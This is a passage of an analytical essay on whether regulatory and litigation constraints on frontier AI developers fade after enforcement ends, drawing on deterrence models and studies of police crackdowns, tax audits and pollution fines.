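# Do regulatory and litigation constraints on AI developers fade after enforcement attention moves on?

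## What it means for a legal constraint to fade

Governments restrain companies through statutes, court orders, fines and settlements, and through the expectation that these will be enforced. Criminologists, economists and lawyers have found that this expectation can weaken after a prosecution or police campaign ends, and that people and firms then drift back towards the conduct that prompted it. The same may happen with frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Regulators and litigants have begun to act against them (a later section covers the actions of 2026). One concern is risky scaling, which means training or deploying more capable models faster than anyone can show that the safeguards work. How far legal action limits it depends partly on how long the effect of that action lasts.

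Suppose a state attorney general sues a developer for releasing a model before finishing the safety tests that state law requires. The developer postpones its next release, hires a testing team and settles. Two years later, the attorney general's technology lawyers are working on other cases, reporters have stopped calling, and a rival is about to launch a better model. The law still requires the tests, but does the developer still run all of them?

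Deterrence means refraining from a violation because of the expected legal consequences. Specific deterrence is the effect of an enforcement action on the party it was taken against, here the developer that settled. General deterrence is the effect on others who learn of the action, such as the rival. NSI (2024), a research company, makes the same distinction in a review of deterrence studies. The two effects may well fade at different speeds, since the rival has only read about the legal bills that the developer had to pay.

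Two further terms come from the criminologist Lawrence Sherman's study of police crackdowns, which the next section discusses. Initial decay is the weakening of a deterrent effect while enforcement continues. Residual deterrence is the effect that remains after enforcement ends. *Foot Patrol in Violent Crime Hot Spots* (Sorg, Haberman and colleagues, 2013) summarises Sherman's explanation for initial decay, which is that offenders overestimate the risk of detection when a crackdown begins, then learn from experience that it is lower. A developer could make the same correction while the case against it is still open.

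### The expected penalty

The usual starting point is a calculation. The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere, and he meant this to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery. For a company that cares only about money, the law deters a violation when

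p × F > g

where p is the probability of a penalty as the company perceives it, F is the size of the penalty and g is the gain from the violation.

An invented example shows how a constraint can fade while the fine stays the same. A developer gains $40 million a year by skipping the required tests, and the penalty is $200 million, so skipping them pays whenever the developer thinks the probability of a penalty is below 20 per cent. Just after the lawsuit it puts that probability at 50 per cent, which makes the expected penalty $100 million, and it runs the tests. No further case follows, and its estimate halves every year, so the expected penalty falls to $50 million after one year and $25 million after two. The developer goes back to skipping tests after about sixteen months, when its estimate falls below 20 per cent. Doubling the fine would delay this by only one year, because one more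 halving of the estimate would offset the increase.

In this formula, probability and size count equally. Becker reported that people with judicial experience commonly think a change in the probability matters more, so the formula probably leaves something out.

The company's estimate can fall without any news because the absence of convictions is itself evidence. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) models a regulator that faces a long series of firms, which can see convictions but not whether the regulator is inspecting. A conviction proves that the regulator was inspecting at the time, and each later period without one is weak evidence that it has stopped. Each such quiet period multiplies the odds that the regulator is still inspecting by (1 − a), where a is the probability that a firm offends. If the odds start even, one quiet period lowers the perceived probability of inspection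 from 50 to about 47 per cent when one firm in ten offends, and to 37.5 per cent when four in ten do. Firms therefore learn little from a quiet period while nearly all of them obey, but more as violations return, so the odds fall faster as the constraint fades.

The model depends on inspections being costly to start. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and antitrust agency, turned to privacy offences by large corporations in the late 2000s, it had to pay for a new forensics laboratory, experts and equipment. A regulator that has paid such costs has a reason to keep inspecting for a while even if few firms are offending, so firms are right to stay cautious after a conviction. Without the start-up cost, this residual deterrence disappears. A higher start-up cost makes it last longer, but also raises the level of offending to which firms eventually return. Long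 residual deterrence therefore doesn't prove that a regulator enforces the law well, and may even be a sign that it is cumbersome.

An alternative, psychological explanation is that people give too much weight to the latest punishment they have heard of. Dilmé and Garrett cite Chen's 2016 study of British soldiers in the First World War. Executions of deserters appear to have reduced desertion modestly, though Chen found no sign that the risk of execution had gone up. A regulator can sustain a well-founded fear by continuing to inspect, but an exaggerated fear will probably wear off even if inspections continue at the same rate.

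### Measuring the speed

A single firm in this calculation flips from obeying to violating at one moment. Firms differ in what they stand to gain, however, so they flip at different times, and the average effect across an industry declines more smoothly. Exponential decay is a convenient way to describe that decline:

E(t) = E0 · exp(−λt)

Here E0 is the initial size of the effect, E(t) is its size after t years, and λ is the rate of decay per year. The half-life, the time the effect takes to halve, is ln 2/λ, or roughly 0.69/λ. If a wave of lawsuits initially cuts violations by 30 per cent and λ is 0.35, the half-life is about two years, and the reduction shrinks to 15 per cent after two years and about 5 per cent after five.

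The formula assumes that the effect shrinks by the same proportion every year and approaches zero, but real cases may not follow that pattern. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, offending returns to its old level after a fixed number of periods without a conviction. A constraint that loses a third of its force and then holds steady has no half-life, because it never falls to half. Residual deterrence should be measured from the end of enforcement, since a measurement that starts when the lawsuit is filed will include any initial decay that happened before enforcement ended.

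### How a constraint weakens, and what holds it up

Perceived risk can fall even when enforcement hasn't slackened, but it can also fall because the regulator has moved its staff elsewhere. In *The retreat from systemic risk regulation*, the law professor John Coffee (2018) described this second pattern in finance after the 2008 crisis, which led Congress to pass the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. He reported a sharp reduction in the Securities and Exchange Commission's enforcement against public companies and the "dismantling or muting" of some agencies. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry, gives a similar account of 2025, when the Trump administration fired Democratic FTC commissioners with a record on technology enforcement and cut staff who enforced existing law against dominant companies.

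Sometimes a constraint fades because the legal instrument itself ends. A consent decree, which is a settlement entered as a court order, binds a company only until it expires or a judge lifts it. Courts can also strike down rules. Coffee gives the example of a Dodd-Frank rule that would have let shareholders put their own board candidates on the company's ballot. A federal appeals court rejected it in 2011 for inadequate cost-benefit analysis. And a new president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, as Trump did in January 2025 with President Biden's order on AI.

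Compliance can also decline because of changes inside the company. For example, the engineer who ran the safety review leaves, her successor inherits a checklist, and after a few releases someone just signs the form without doing the review. The expected-penalty calculation doesn't account for this kind of decline, because nobody at the company has decided to violate anything.

By contrast, a company that responds to a rise in the gain may be calculating very carefully. In the example above, the developer still obeys after one year, when the expected penalty is $50 million and the gain is $40 million. If a rival's launch makes early release worth $60 million, deterrence ends that day, even though the perceived risk hasn't changed. Coffee quotes Charles Prince, then head of Citigroup, who said in 2007, "As long as the music is playing, you've got to get up and dance!" Coffee takes this to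 mean that banks dared not fall behind their rivals, even with the problems in plain view.

Finally, a rule can lose its effect as the technology changes. *Addressing the Regulatory Sine Curve* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2013) describes the general pattern in finance, where lawmakers write fixed rules, conditions change, and the rules are then relaxed and revised. Companies can also move their activity outside a rule's reach. Some US banks moved swap trades to foreign subsidiaries, and the regulator treated those trades as outside its jurisdiction if the parent bank did not guarantee them. A rule that covered only AI models above a certain amount of training computation would likewise miss capable models if developers learned to reach the same capability with less.

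A few things, however, keep a constraint going, and one is money already spent on compliance. Suppose $25 million of the developer's $40 million gain was the one-time cost of building a test facility, paid in the first year. After that, skipping the tests saves only $15 million, so the perceived probability has to fall below 7.5 per cent before the violation pays. If the estimate halves every year, that takes about two years and nine months instead of sixteen months.

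A lawsuit can also leave information with courts, auditors and journalists, such as documents, test results and testimony, that the next enforcer can use. This lowers the start-up cost of enforcement in Dilmé and Garrett's model. Each conviction then deters offending for a shorter time, but average offending over the long run can still fall because the regulator resumes enforcement more readily.

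Compliance staff notice lapses, and their jobs depend on the work continuing. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) makes this point about government agencies, whose professional staff defend both their jobs and their right to set the standards of the service. It seems reasonable to expect something similar of a company's testing team, though a chief executive can dissolve a team far more easily than Congress can abolish an agency.

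### Why attention falls

Enforcement attention is the staff, inspections, litigation and public scrutiny directed at a party or practice at a given time. Two accounts give different causes for why it rarely stays high.

In *Up and down with ecology*, the economist Downs (1972) described how public attention fades through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". First, a problem exists and perhaps alarms some experts, but few others notice. Second, a dramatic event alarms the public, who are confident that something can be done quickly. Third, people gradually realise what a solution would cost, and that many of them benefit from the arrangements behind the problem. Fourth, interest declines as some people become discouraged, threatened or bored, and a newer issue takes over. Fifth, the problem lingers in a "twilight realm" of lesser attention, with occasional revivals. Problems are most prone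 to this cycle when they harm a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and lack lasting drama.

Downs wrote that agencies and programmes founded during a period of public excitement "almost always persist" after it fades. Peters and Hogwood tested this on 2,071 foundings, replacements and abolitions of US federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. In the five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it averaged 66 per cent higher afterwards. This supports Downs, though the general growth of government could account for part of the difference, and a count of agencies does not measure whether companies obeyed them. Opinion polls suggest that public support can also outlast attention. Resources for the Future's *Environment an Enduring Concern* found that pollution had largely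 vanished from Americans' answers about the country's biggest problems, while support for environmental protection held up.

Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, attributed the fading of reform to the balance of organised interests. He built on the economist Mancur Olson's argument that small, cohesive, well-funded groups out-organise large, scattered ones such as investors or bank depositors. A crisis temporarily suspends this advantage because ambitious politicians then find it worthwhile to organise the scattered majority, and reform passes. When the crisis subsides, the industry regains its advantage. Regulators then implement the law equivocally and enforce it tepidly, and the statute eventually erodes. Coffee called this pattern the "regulatory sine curve". The length of the cycle varies widely. By his later account, the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which kept commercial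 banks out of underwriting securities, stood largely untouched for about half a century, whereas Dodd-Frank had "at most a window of a few years".

The legal scholar Roberta Romano disputed the premise. She argued that financial firms are often divided over regulation, that public pension funds and unions are also organised and influential, and that laws passed in a crisis do not always serve the public, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation* (2013). Coffee conceded part of the last point. He thought, for instance, that Dodd-Frank's original $50 billion threshold for closely regulating a bank was probably too low, so loosening a rule sometimes corrects a mistake in it. He had a better reply to the point about pension funds and unions. Limits on systemic risk may reduce lending and employment, he argued, so even the groups that usually represent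 investors may side with the industry. The same argument would apply to AI wherever the groups that might defend a limit also want the benefits they expect from faster development.

Downs's and Coffee's accounts are largely compatible. An agency can outlive the public excitement, as Downs expected, and still enforce weaker rules with fewer people, as Coffee described. Coffee also thought that institutions affect how quickly regulation weakens. In 2018 he saw no comparable deregulation in Europe, and suggested that no single election or party there could capture the European Commission. The AI Now Institute's account of AI policy suggests that this protection has limits. In February 2025 the Commission withdrew its planned directive on AI liability, and the institute describes growing pressure to apply the laws already passed so flexibly that they have less effect, even though their text is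 unchanged.

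## Police crackdowns and tax audits

Police crackdowns start and stop on known dates, which makes it easier to study whether the effects of enforcement fade after it ends. Offenders have to judge the risk of arrest from what they see on the street and hear from others. An audited taxpayer, by contrast, gets a letter, has to hand over records, and knows afterwards that the tax authority has a better idea of what they earn. Researchers have mostly followed the after-effects of crackdowns for weeks or months, whereas audits can change what people report for five years.

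### Crackdowns

In 1990 Sherman reviewed 18 case studies of police crackdowns, which he defined as sudden increases in police presence, sanctions and threats of arrest, aimed either at particular offences or at all offences in a particular place. Fifteen showed an initial deterrent effect, which was long-lasting in two. In most of the longer crackdowns that worked initially, the effect soon began to weaken, sometimes even though police kept up their presence or increased the sanctions. Five studies with data from after the crackdown showed deterrence continuing well beyond its end. In two cases this residual deterrence lasted longer than the crackdown.

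One of Sherman's cases was a six-month crackdown on parking violations and street crime in the Georgetown district of Washington. According to Dilmé and Garrett, arrests and fines rose steeply and crime fell modestly. At least a month after the crackdown ended, residents still believed that offenders were more likely to be caught.

If the effect weakens during a long crackdown and lingers after a short one, police may achieve more by leaving early. Sherman therefore proposed short crackdowns that rotate among many targets. If a squad spends two weeks in each neighbourhood and the effect lasts another two, its work benefits two neighbourhoods at any time. He recognised that the proposal raised ethical and legal questions and wanted experiments to test it. The case studies were weak evidence for a policy, especially since police tend to crack down when offending is unusually high, and it might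 have fallen anyway.

In a randomised experiment in 2009, Philadelphia's police sent 240 newly trained officers to patrol on foot, in pairs, in 60 small areas with a lot of violent crime. Researchers had picked these at random from 120 such areas, and the other 60 got only the usual car patrols. Officers covered each beat for 16 hours a day, five days a week, for either 22 or 12 weeks. Sorg and colleagues estimated that, compared with the control areas, violent crime was about 16 per cent lower on the 22-week beats and about 20 per cent lower on the 12-week beats. On the longer beats, the estimated gap shrank from 22 per cent in the first fortnight to 2 per cent in the last. Sorg and colleagues found no significant decay on the shorter beats, and took the difference as some support for Sherman's advice.

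The evidence that the effect faded is weaker than it looks. The statistical model assumed that the effect declined in a straight line and estimated only its size, so the effect in the first of the eleven fortnights had to be eleven times the effect in the last. By a rough calculation, a steady 16 per cent reduction would have produced almost the same estimate, so this test can't establish that the longer patrols lost their effect, though they may well have.

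In the three months after the experimental patrols ended, Sorg and colleagues found no significant difference between the patrolled areas and the control areas. Some commanders kept officers on foot patrol after the experiment, though less often and sometimes in other places, which should have made a lingering effect easier to find. A small lingering effect remains possible. On the 12-week beats, violent crime was an estimated 11 per cent lower than in the control areas, but the estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

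While the patrols were running, the target areas had 90 fewer violent crimes relative to the controls, but 37 crimes moved to the surrounding streets. After the patrols ended, crime fell by nearly 15 per cent in those streets and 5 per cent in the control areas, but barely changed in the target areas. Sorg and colleagues suggested that displaced offenders had returned to their old locations, though they called this speculative because they had not tracked individual offenders.

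Checkpoints for drunk drivers in the Indian state of Rajasthan had a more durable effect. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2024), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, randomly assigned some police stations to hold evening checkpoints at the best spot for catching drunk drivers, others to rotate their checkpoints among three spots on random days, and a control group to hold none. The campaigns ran for one to three months in 2010 and 2011, with up to three checkpoints a week at each station. Drivers had almost no previous experience of such enforcement. Surveyors who visited the control stations on 925 nights saw police running a checkpoint on only seven.

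During the campaign and the 90 days after it, night-time accidents fell by 17 per cent and deaths by 25 per cent across all the stations with checkpoints. Banerjee and colleagues attribute these figures to the rotating checkpoints alone in their abstract, but their detailed results show that accidents fell by 35 per cent and deaths by 36 per cent at the stations with rotating checkpoints, although the estimate for deaths is only marginally significant. Fixed checkpoints had no significant effect on either, probably because drivers learned to take another road. With rotating checkpoints, the reduction was almost as strong in the 90 days after the campaign as during it.

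A week after the campaign, police held one more checkpoint in each area, always at the second-best spot. They caught 63 per cent fewer drunk drivers in the areas with rotating checkpoints than in the control areas. In areas where the earlier checkpoints had all been on a different road, they caught 32 per cent fewer, but the researchers estimated that this reduction lasted only 39 days.

Deterrence outlasted the police in Rajasthan but not, as far as anyone could measure, in Philadelphia. One likely reason is that a robber in Philadelphia could see whether two officers were standing on the corner, while a driver in Rajasthan who met no checkpoint one night couldn't tell whether the campaign was over or the police were on another road.

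The Rajasthan study also suggests that Sherman's advice to keep crackdowns short suits people who already take the enforcer seriously. Banerjee and colleagues used their data to simulate different campaigns. For drivers who had never met this kind of enforcement, the best campaign lasted 100 days, because it took that long to convince them that police were checking every road. If drivers had known the police's strategy from the start, 20 days would have been best, with 90 per cent of the checkpoints on the most popular road.

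### Why firms stay cautious after a conviction

A police force or regulator that has scared everyone into obeying has little reason to keep looking for offenders. If people know this, their fear should vanish as soon as they start to obey. In Dilmé and Garrett's model, the fear persists because inspections are costly to start.

In each period of the model, a new firm decides whether to offend while the regulator decides whether to inspect. The firm gains from offending if the regulator isn't inspecting and pays a penalty if it is. Inspecting costs the regulator c per period, and a conviction is worth y to it. The regulator also pays S whenever it starts inspecting after a break. Adding a cost of stopping would not change the results, because S can include it.

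When S is zero, firms offend at a rate of c/y, which is just enough to make inspections worthwhile. If c is 1 and y is 20, that rate is 5 per cent. Inspections would be a waste of money if firms never offended, but if they always offended, the regulator would always inspect and firms would no longer gain from offending. Past convictions have no effect because the regulator faces the same choice in every period.

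Now let S be 5. Starting inspections must bring in enough to cover this cost, which gives the condition

S = −c + a\*y + (1 − a\*)δS

where a\* is the rate of offending in quiet times and δ is the weight that the regulator gives to the next period relative to the present one. The regulator pays c and has a probability a\* of winning a conviction. If it doesn't win one, it at least enters the next period with inspections already running, which saves it from paying S then. Rearranging gives

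a\* = [c + (1 − δ)S] / (y − δS)

With δ at 0.99, firms offend about 7 per cent of the time instead of 5.

Firms offend less after a conviction. If the regulator were certain to keep inspecting, firms would offend so rarely that the regulator would do better to stop. The regulator therefore stops with some probability right after the conviction, and firms treat inspection as likely but not certain.

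A regulator that continues loses money at first because it has few offenders to catch, but it avoids paying S again later. Once offending has returned to 7 per cent after enough quiet periods, a regulator that had stopped starts again with some probability, and the next conviction sets off the same sequence.

Dilmé and Garrett suggest a way to distinguish this well-founded caution from overreaction to recent news. If inspections continue at a constant rate and firms merely overreact, convictions should become rarer just after each conviction, because fewer firms are offending. In their model, convictions can become rarer or more common. They cite the rise in arrests in Georgetown as evidence against a purely psychological explanation. That seems a weak test, since arrests would be expected to rise during any crackdown. A month after the Georgetown crackdown ended, residents' fear was out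 of date, which Dilmé and Garrett attribute to imperfect information.

Each firm in the model acts once and then disappears, so the model covers general deterrence but not how a convicted firm behaves later. Dilmé and Garrett also assume that the regulator wants convictions for their own sake. When they assume instead that it cares only about reducing offences, residual deterrence can still occur, but it is also possible that the regulator never inspects because firms would ignore a conviction.

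### Tax audits

Tax audits provide much better evidence on specific deterrence. Some tax authorities select returns for audit at random, so researchers can compare audited taxpayers with similar taxpayers who were not audited. Advani, Elming and Shaw (2019), in *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits*, studied more than 53,000 returns that the UK authority selected this way between the tax years 1998/99 and 2008/09. The returns came from the roughly one-third of taxpayers who have to file, including self-employed people and landlords. The authority audited about two-thirds of the returns it selected, and 36 per cent of completed audits uncovered an underpayment.

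Audited people reported more tax in later years than the comparison group. The difference peaked two years after the audited tax year, remained statistically significant for five years and was close to zero by the eighth. It probably peaked late because many people had filed their next return before the audit began or before they knew its result. Over five years, the additional tax came to about £1,230 per audit, or 1.5 times the £826 the average audit recovered directly. In the published version, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) attribute 60 to 65 per cent of the revenue from audits to this change in reporting. A tax authority that counted only what its auditors recovered would therefore do too few audits.

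How quickly the effect of an audit faded depended heavily on the type of income. The effect on reported self-employment income and dividends had almost gone three years after its peak. For pensions, about 80 per cent of the peak effect remained after six years. If that decline were exponential, the half-life would be nearly 19 years, compared with less than three for self-employment income. However, the pension estimate is too imprecise to rule out no decline at all.

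Advani and colleagues think the difference comes from what the authority learns from an audit. A pension changes little from year to year, so if an audit finds that a retired person left out £3,000 of pension income, leaving it out again the next year would be obvious. A plumber's profits go up and down, so after a few years the authority can't tell from the old audit whether a low figure is a lie or the result of a bad year.

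Advani and colleagues compared the information explanation with two others. If audits made people expect harsher penalties, the effect should be permanent. If audits made people think detection was more likely, the effect should fade at the same speed for all types of income. Neither prediction fits the results. The information explanation also predicts that people with correct returns won't respond, because the authority has learned nothing that constrains them. These people did not respond, while people with errors reported more tax afterwards whether or not they had received a penalty.

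The comparison between types of income is noisy, and people who live on pensions may differ from people who run businesses, so the researchers also looked at individuals with two types of income. The effect of an audit faded faster for the less stable type in eight of ten comparisons, which would happen by chance about 5.5 per cent of the time.

Studies elsewhere found similar results. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* examined random audits in Norway of a single item on the tax return. People who had made an error on that item complied better for six years, even though they had paid no penalty. *The Deterrence Effect of Real-World Operational Tax Audits* examined ordinary audits, in which authorities choose whom to audit. It also found a lasting increase in reported income, but only where the authority had assessed additional income.

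In *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2018) studied random audits that the US Internal Revenue Service carried out between 2006 and 2009. According to Advani and colleagues, the cumulative effect over five years was again about 1.5 times the amount recovered directly. The effect was short-lived for income that no third party reported. When an employer or bank reports income to the tax authority, a computer can compare those figures with the return every year, so the checking continues long after the audit ends. People with volatile incomes soon went back to their old behaviour. DeBacker and colleagues also found that sophisticated taxpayers responded less to audits, which suggests that the effects may be weaker in large companies.

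If an audit's effect lasts because of what the auditor learns about the taxpayer, thorough audits may be worth their cost. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) report that an average face-to-face audit in the United States costs $6,418, against $564 for an audit by correspondence, and that tight budgets have probably encouraged a shift to the cheaper kind. An auditor who queries one line of a return by post learns less about the taxpayer, so I expect the effect to fade sooner.

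### The bomb crater effect

In some laboratory experiments, people complied less just after an audit. Researchers call this the bomb crater effect, after soldiers in the First World War who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a shell was unlikely to land in the same place twice. Advani and colleagues cite two experiments with students, from 2007 and 2009, that found this pattern.

Participants may believe that another audit is unlikely so soon after the last one. That belief is wrong in an experiment where the risk of an audit is the same every round, but it may be a sensible guess about a real tax authority with limited staff. Another explanation is "loss repair", in which people resent what the audit cost them and cheat to get the money back.

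The effect seems to be less common outside the laboratory. A 2013 experiment with actual taxpayers instead of students did not find it, and neither did Advani and colleagues in UK tax records. *Behavioral responses to taxpayer audits* (Gemmell and Ratto, 2012) had reported a similar effect, in which UK taxpayers became less compliant after an audit cleared them. Advani and colleagues object that this study compared people who had passed an audit with a random group of taxpayers, many of whom would have failed one. When they made the fairer comparison, between people who had passed an audit and people who would pass a later one, the drop disappeared.

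Kasper and Rablen (2022), in *Tax compliance after an audit*, predict that audits raise later compliance on average, but that the effect is hard to distinguish from zero when many audits don't lead to fines. This could explain why some field studies find little effect, but not why students in laboratory experiments comply less after an audit.

### Large, well-advised companies

*Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) is the most relevant tax study for AI developers and the least reassuring. It found that US corporations became gradually more aggressive in reducing their taxes for a few years after an audit, then became sharply less so. The researchers consider this consistent with strategic behaviour and with companies revising their estimates of the audit risk. A company that has just been audited may reasonably expect a few years to pass before the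 next audit.

An AI developer could make the same calculation after settling a lawsuit. The analogy is loose because a tax audit is private and fairly routine, while a case about AI safety would attract publicity and might leave the developer under a court order. Even so, a regulator shouldn't assume a company will be most careful just after a case closes.

Large companies can also tell more easily than drivers in Rajasthan whether enforcement is continuing. Their lawyers follow the regulator's court filings, budget and staff changes, and a company under investigation will usually receive demands for documents. When those demands stop, the company is more like a Philadelphia offender who sees that the officers have gone. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so they could fairly easily follow a regulator that rotated its attention among them. Convictions would be rare in such a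 small industry, so companies could infer little from a year without one. In Dilmé and Garrett's model this would make caution fade more slowly, but I suspect that what the lawyers can find out directly would matter more.

Like those drivers, developers have little experience of enforcement. One brief campaign may not convince them that a regulator will keep checking, especially if the campaign focuses on a single company or practice.

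The decay rates from tax studies shouldn't be applied to AI developers, because they are averages over thousands of people, most of whom can do little damage individually. If five developers keep testing their models properly and one stops, average compliance is still high, but the one that stopped may cause most of the harm.

The role of information probably carries over better. A lawsuit might reveal who at a developer has the authority to stop a release, and that could remain useful to a regulator for years. Test results for a model go out of date when the developer replaces it, often within months, so they resemble the plumber's profits more than the pension. A regulator could get more lasting information from regular reports by outsiders, such as a cloud provider's record of how much computing power a developer has used.

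## Pollution fines and inspections

Pollution fines are public, and large US factories must file monthly reports of what they discharge into rivers, whether or not an inspector has visited. Researchers can therefore follow both the fined company and its neighbours for years after a penalty. Studies of tax audits mostly show how the audited taxpayer reacts, because audits are private.

### A fine on one paper mill

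Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, studied 217 large US pulp, paper and paperboard mills between 1988 and 1996. The mills reported how much they discharged into the water of suspended solids and of organic matter, which uses up the oxygen in a river. The mills exceeded their limits 423 times, and regulators, mostly state agencies, imposed 24 fines averaging $48,000, or about one fine for every 18 violations and $2,700 per violation.

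For each mill and month, Shimshack and Ward recorded whether the regulator had fined any mill in the state during the past year, whether it had fined one in the year before that, and whether the fined mill was this one. They then estimated how these fines changed the probability of a violation, controlling for differences between states and mills, the season and the general trend. For each fine, they calculated the percentage difference between the state's predicted violation rates with and without it.

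An additional fine on a mill reduced the probability of a violation across the state by about 64 per cent in the following year. The reduction at the fined mill itself was slightly larger, at 67 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the raw data, violation rates were 62 per cent lower in the years after a fine than in other years.

Regulators fine mills that have been doing badly, some of which would have improved anyway, but this can't explain much of the result. The average fine came more than five months after the violation, whereas unusually bad spells ended within about four months, and most of the improvement happened at mills that the regulator hadn't fined. Agencies may also impose fines when they are becoming stricter in other ways that mills notice, which is harder to rule out.

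Shimshack and Ward attribute the effect to the regulator's reputation. A mill knows what it saves by polluting, but it has to guess how an agency with wide discretion will respond. When the agency fines one mill, all the mills in the state raise their estimates of its willingness to punish, and the fined mill learns little that the others don't. When the agency lets violations pass, the mills lower those estimates. Mills that suspect the agency's policy is changing also give more weight to recent events, so an old fine influences them less each year.

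### How quickly the reputation fades

The estimated reduction in violations was 64 per cent in the first year after a fine and 27 per cent in the second. If the decline were exponential, the half-life would be about ten months. However, the second-year estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and by a rough calculation even the drop between the two years is only borderline statistically significant. Shimshack and Ward also ran a simpler model on state averages, in which the second-year effect was nearly two-thirds of the first-year effect, which would imply a half-life of about 19 months. The reputation probably does fade, but we can't tell from these data whether it loses most of its force after a year or keeps more than half.

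Shimshack (2007) reviewed the research for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in *Monitoring, Enforcement, & Environmental Compliance*. He considered it well established that enforcement against one company deters others. He classed the decay of that effect as "suggested, but not conclusively demonstrated", a category for findings supported by three or fewer notable studies, with no strong evidence against them. His estimate that more than half of the effect disappears within two years came from his own work with Ward on a single industry. He suggested that the EPA survey companies about how long their fear of enforcement lasts.

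The review also covers a later study of 251 mills, in which water pollution across a state fell by about 7 per cent in the year after a fine. Most of the reduction came from mills that were already complying and went further below their limits. Discharges vary from month to month, so a mill that fears a fine leaves itself a margin for error. A regulator that counts only violations may not notice when the effect of a fine starts to fade, because mills can discharge more and still stay within their limits.

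Enforcement can also become less effective over time, even when it is repeated. Shimshack cites a study of workplace safety by Gray and Mendeloff, who found that a federal inspection reduced injuries by about 19 per cent in 1979–85, 11 per cent in 1987–91 and only 1 per cent in 1992–98. Inspections that led to penalties had a stronger effect than those that didn't.

### Orders without fines

Regulators also took 44 formal actions against the paper mills that carried no fine. Most were administrative orders, notices of non-compliance or consent orders (settlements that an agency enforces itself). Shimshack and Ward found no detectable effect on the mills that received them or on other mills in the first or second year. They thought this unsurprising because the actions cost the mills little or no money. In the expected-penalty calculation, an order without a fine deters only if it makes a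 later fine seem more likely, and the mills apparently didn't think it did.

Such orders may still have some effect, since with only 44 of them the study could easily have missed a modest one. Regulators also tended to send them to habitual violators. In a basic version of the model, mills that had received an order were more likely to violate the next year, and this association disappeared only after the model accounted for each mill's usual record.

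Ordinary inspections reduced violations in the following year, but the estimated effect in the second year was a sixth as large and not statistically significant. Shimshack and Ward found this plausible because inspectors partly look for maintenance problems. Fixing a leaking valve prevents some violations but teaches managers little about how the agency will treat later ones.

### The experience of a first fine

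Companies may not follow their regulator as closely as the reputation account assumes. Shimshack describes a survey of 233 firms by Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan. In that survey, 89 per cent could recall enforcement against another firm, and 63 per cent had taken some environmental action after hearing of such a case, but respondents often couldn't recall details such as the size of the penalty. The researchers concluded that these cases may work more by reminding managers to pay attention than by frightening them.

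Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Can Punishment Generate Specific Deterrence without Updating?*, tested whether a fine changes behaviour when the risk of another stays the same, an effect they call experiential deterrence. In 2002 and 2003 they surveyed environmental managers at 268 US chemical plants and asked them to imagine two years of operation. Better maintenance would cost $10,000 a year and reduce the chance of a $10,000 fine from 10 to 1 per cent. After the managers chose for the first year, the interviewers told all of them that their plant had been fined, then offered the same choice for the second year with the same costs and odds.

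The share choosing better maintenance rose from 87 to 92 per cent. Among managers who answered both questions, 20 of the 32 who had refused it in the first year accepted it in the second, while seven others switched from accepting to refusing. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and it was estimated at less than two percentage points in a statistical model that allowed for plant characteristics. The question was also hypothetical, and no comparison group answered it twice without an imaginary fine in between, so some managers may have just reconsidered.

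The managers were clearly not just minimising their expected costs. Better maintenance cost $10,000 and saved $900 a year in expected fines, so they should have refused it both times if cost were all that mattered. Earnhart and Friesen point out that real chemical plants also tend to pollute much less than their permits allow.

If a fine had this effect on real companies, the fined paper mills should have improved more than their neighbours. The estimates weakly suggest that they did, but 24 fines are too few to be sure. None of the chemical plants had paid a fine in the previous two years, so the survey also provides little evidence about companies that regulators punish often. Earnhart and Friesen suggest that people judge a risk by how easily they can recall an example of it. If so, the effect should weaken as the memory fades, but they leave open how long it lasts.

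### When nobody is measuring

The paper mills had to report their pollution every month. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, many official monitors measured airborne particles only one day in six, on dates the EPA published before the year began. A site cost about $21,000 a year on this schedule, compared with $41,000 for daily measurements.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around sites where EPA monitors took measurements only every sixth day. Particle pollution was 1.6 per cent lower on monitored days. The gap did not appear around sites that measured every day, and it disappeared when the six-day monitors were retired. Hardly anything else that affects air quality follows a six-day cycle, so the gap is good evidence that someone was responding to the schedule.

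The gap was much larger than average, at more than 7 per cent, when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost zero when the same county's air had recently been clean. The evidence also suggests that polluters cut emissions on monitored days without increasing them on other days to compensate.

The EPA applies this limit to counties rather than individual factories. A county that exceeds it faces stricter rules for its industry and may lose federal highway funding, so local governments also benefit from good readings. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, Zou found that officials were 10 per cent more likely on monitored days to issue public air-quality warnings, which ask residents to pollute less. Some local officials may also have skipped measurements when they expected bad air. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What’s Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*,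 tested more than 1,300 monitors for signs of this and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas.

A regulator relying on the official readings would overestimate how much the rule reduced pollution. If pollution falls by 1.6 per cent on one day in six and not at all on the others, the average falls by less than 0.3 per cent. The readings could also show the same improvement for years, so the regulator would see no fading.

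### Inspectors who leave after a month

In 2016 and 2017, China's central government sent environmental inspectors to its cities in rotation, for about a month at a time. Karplus and Wu (2023), in *Dynamic responses of SO(2) pollution to China's environmental inspections*, measured the effect on coal power plants. They could separate the effect of an inspection from nationwide changes because the inspectors reached different cities at different times.

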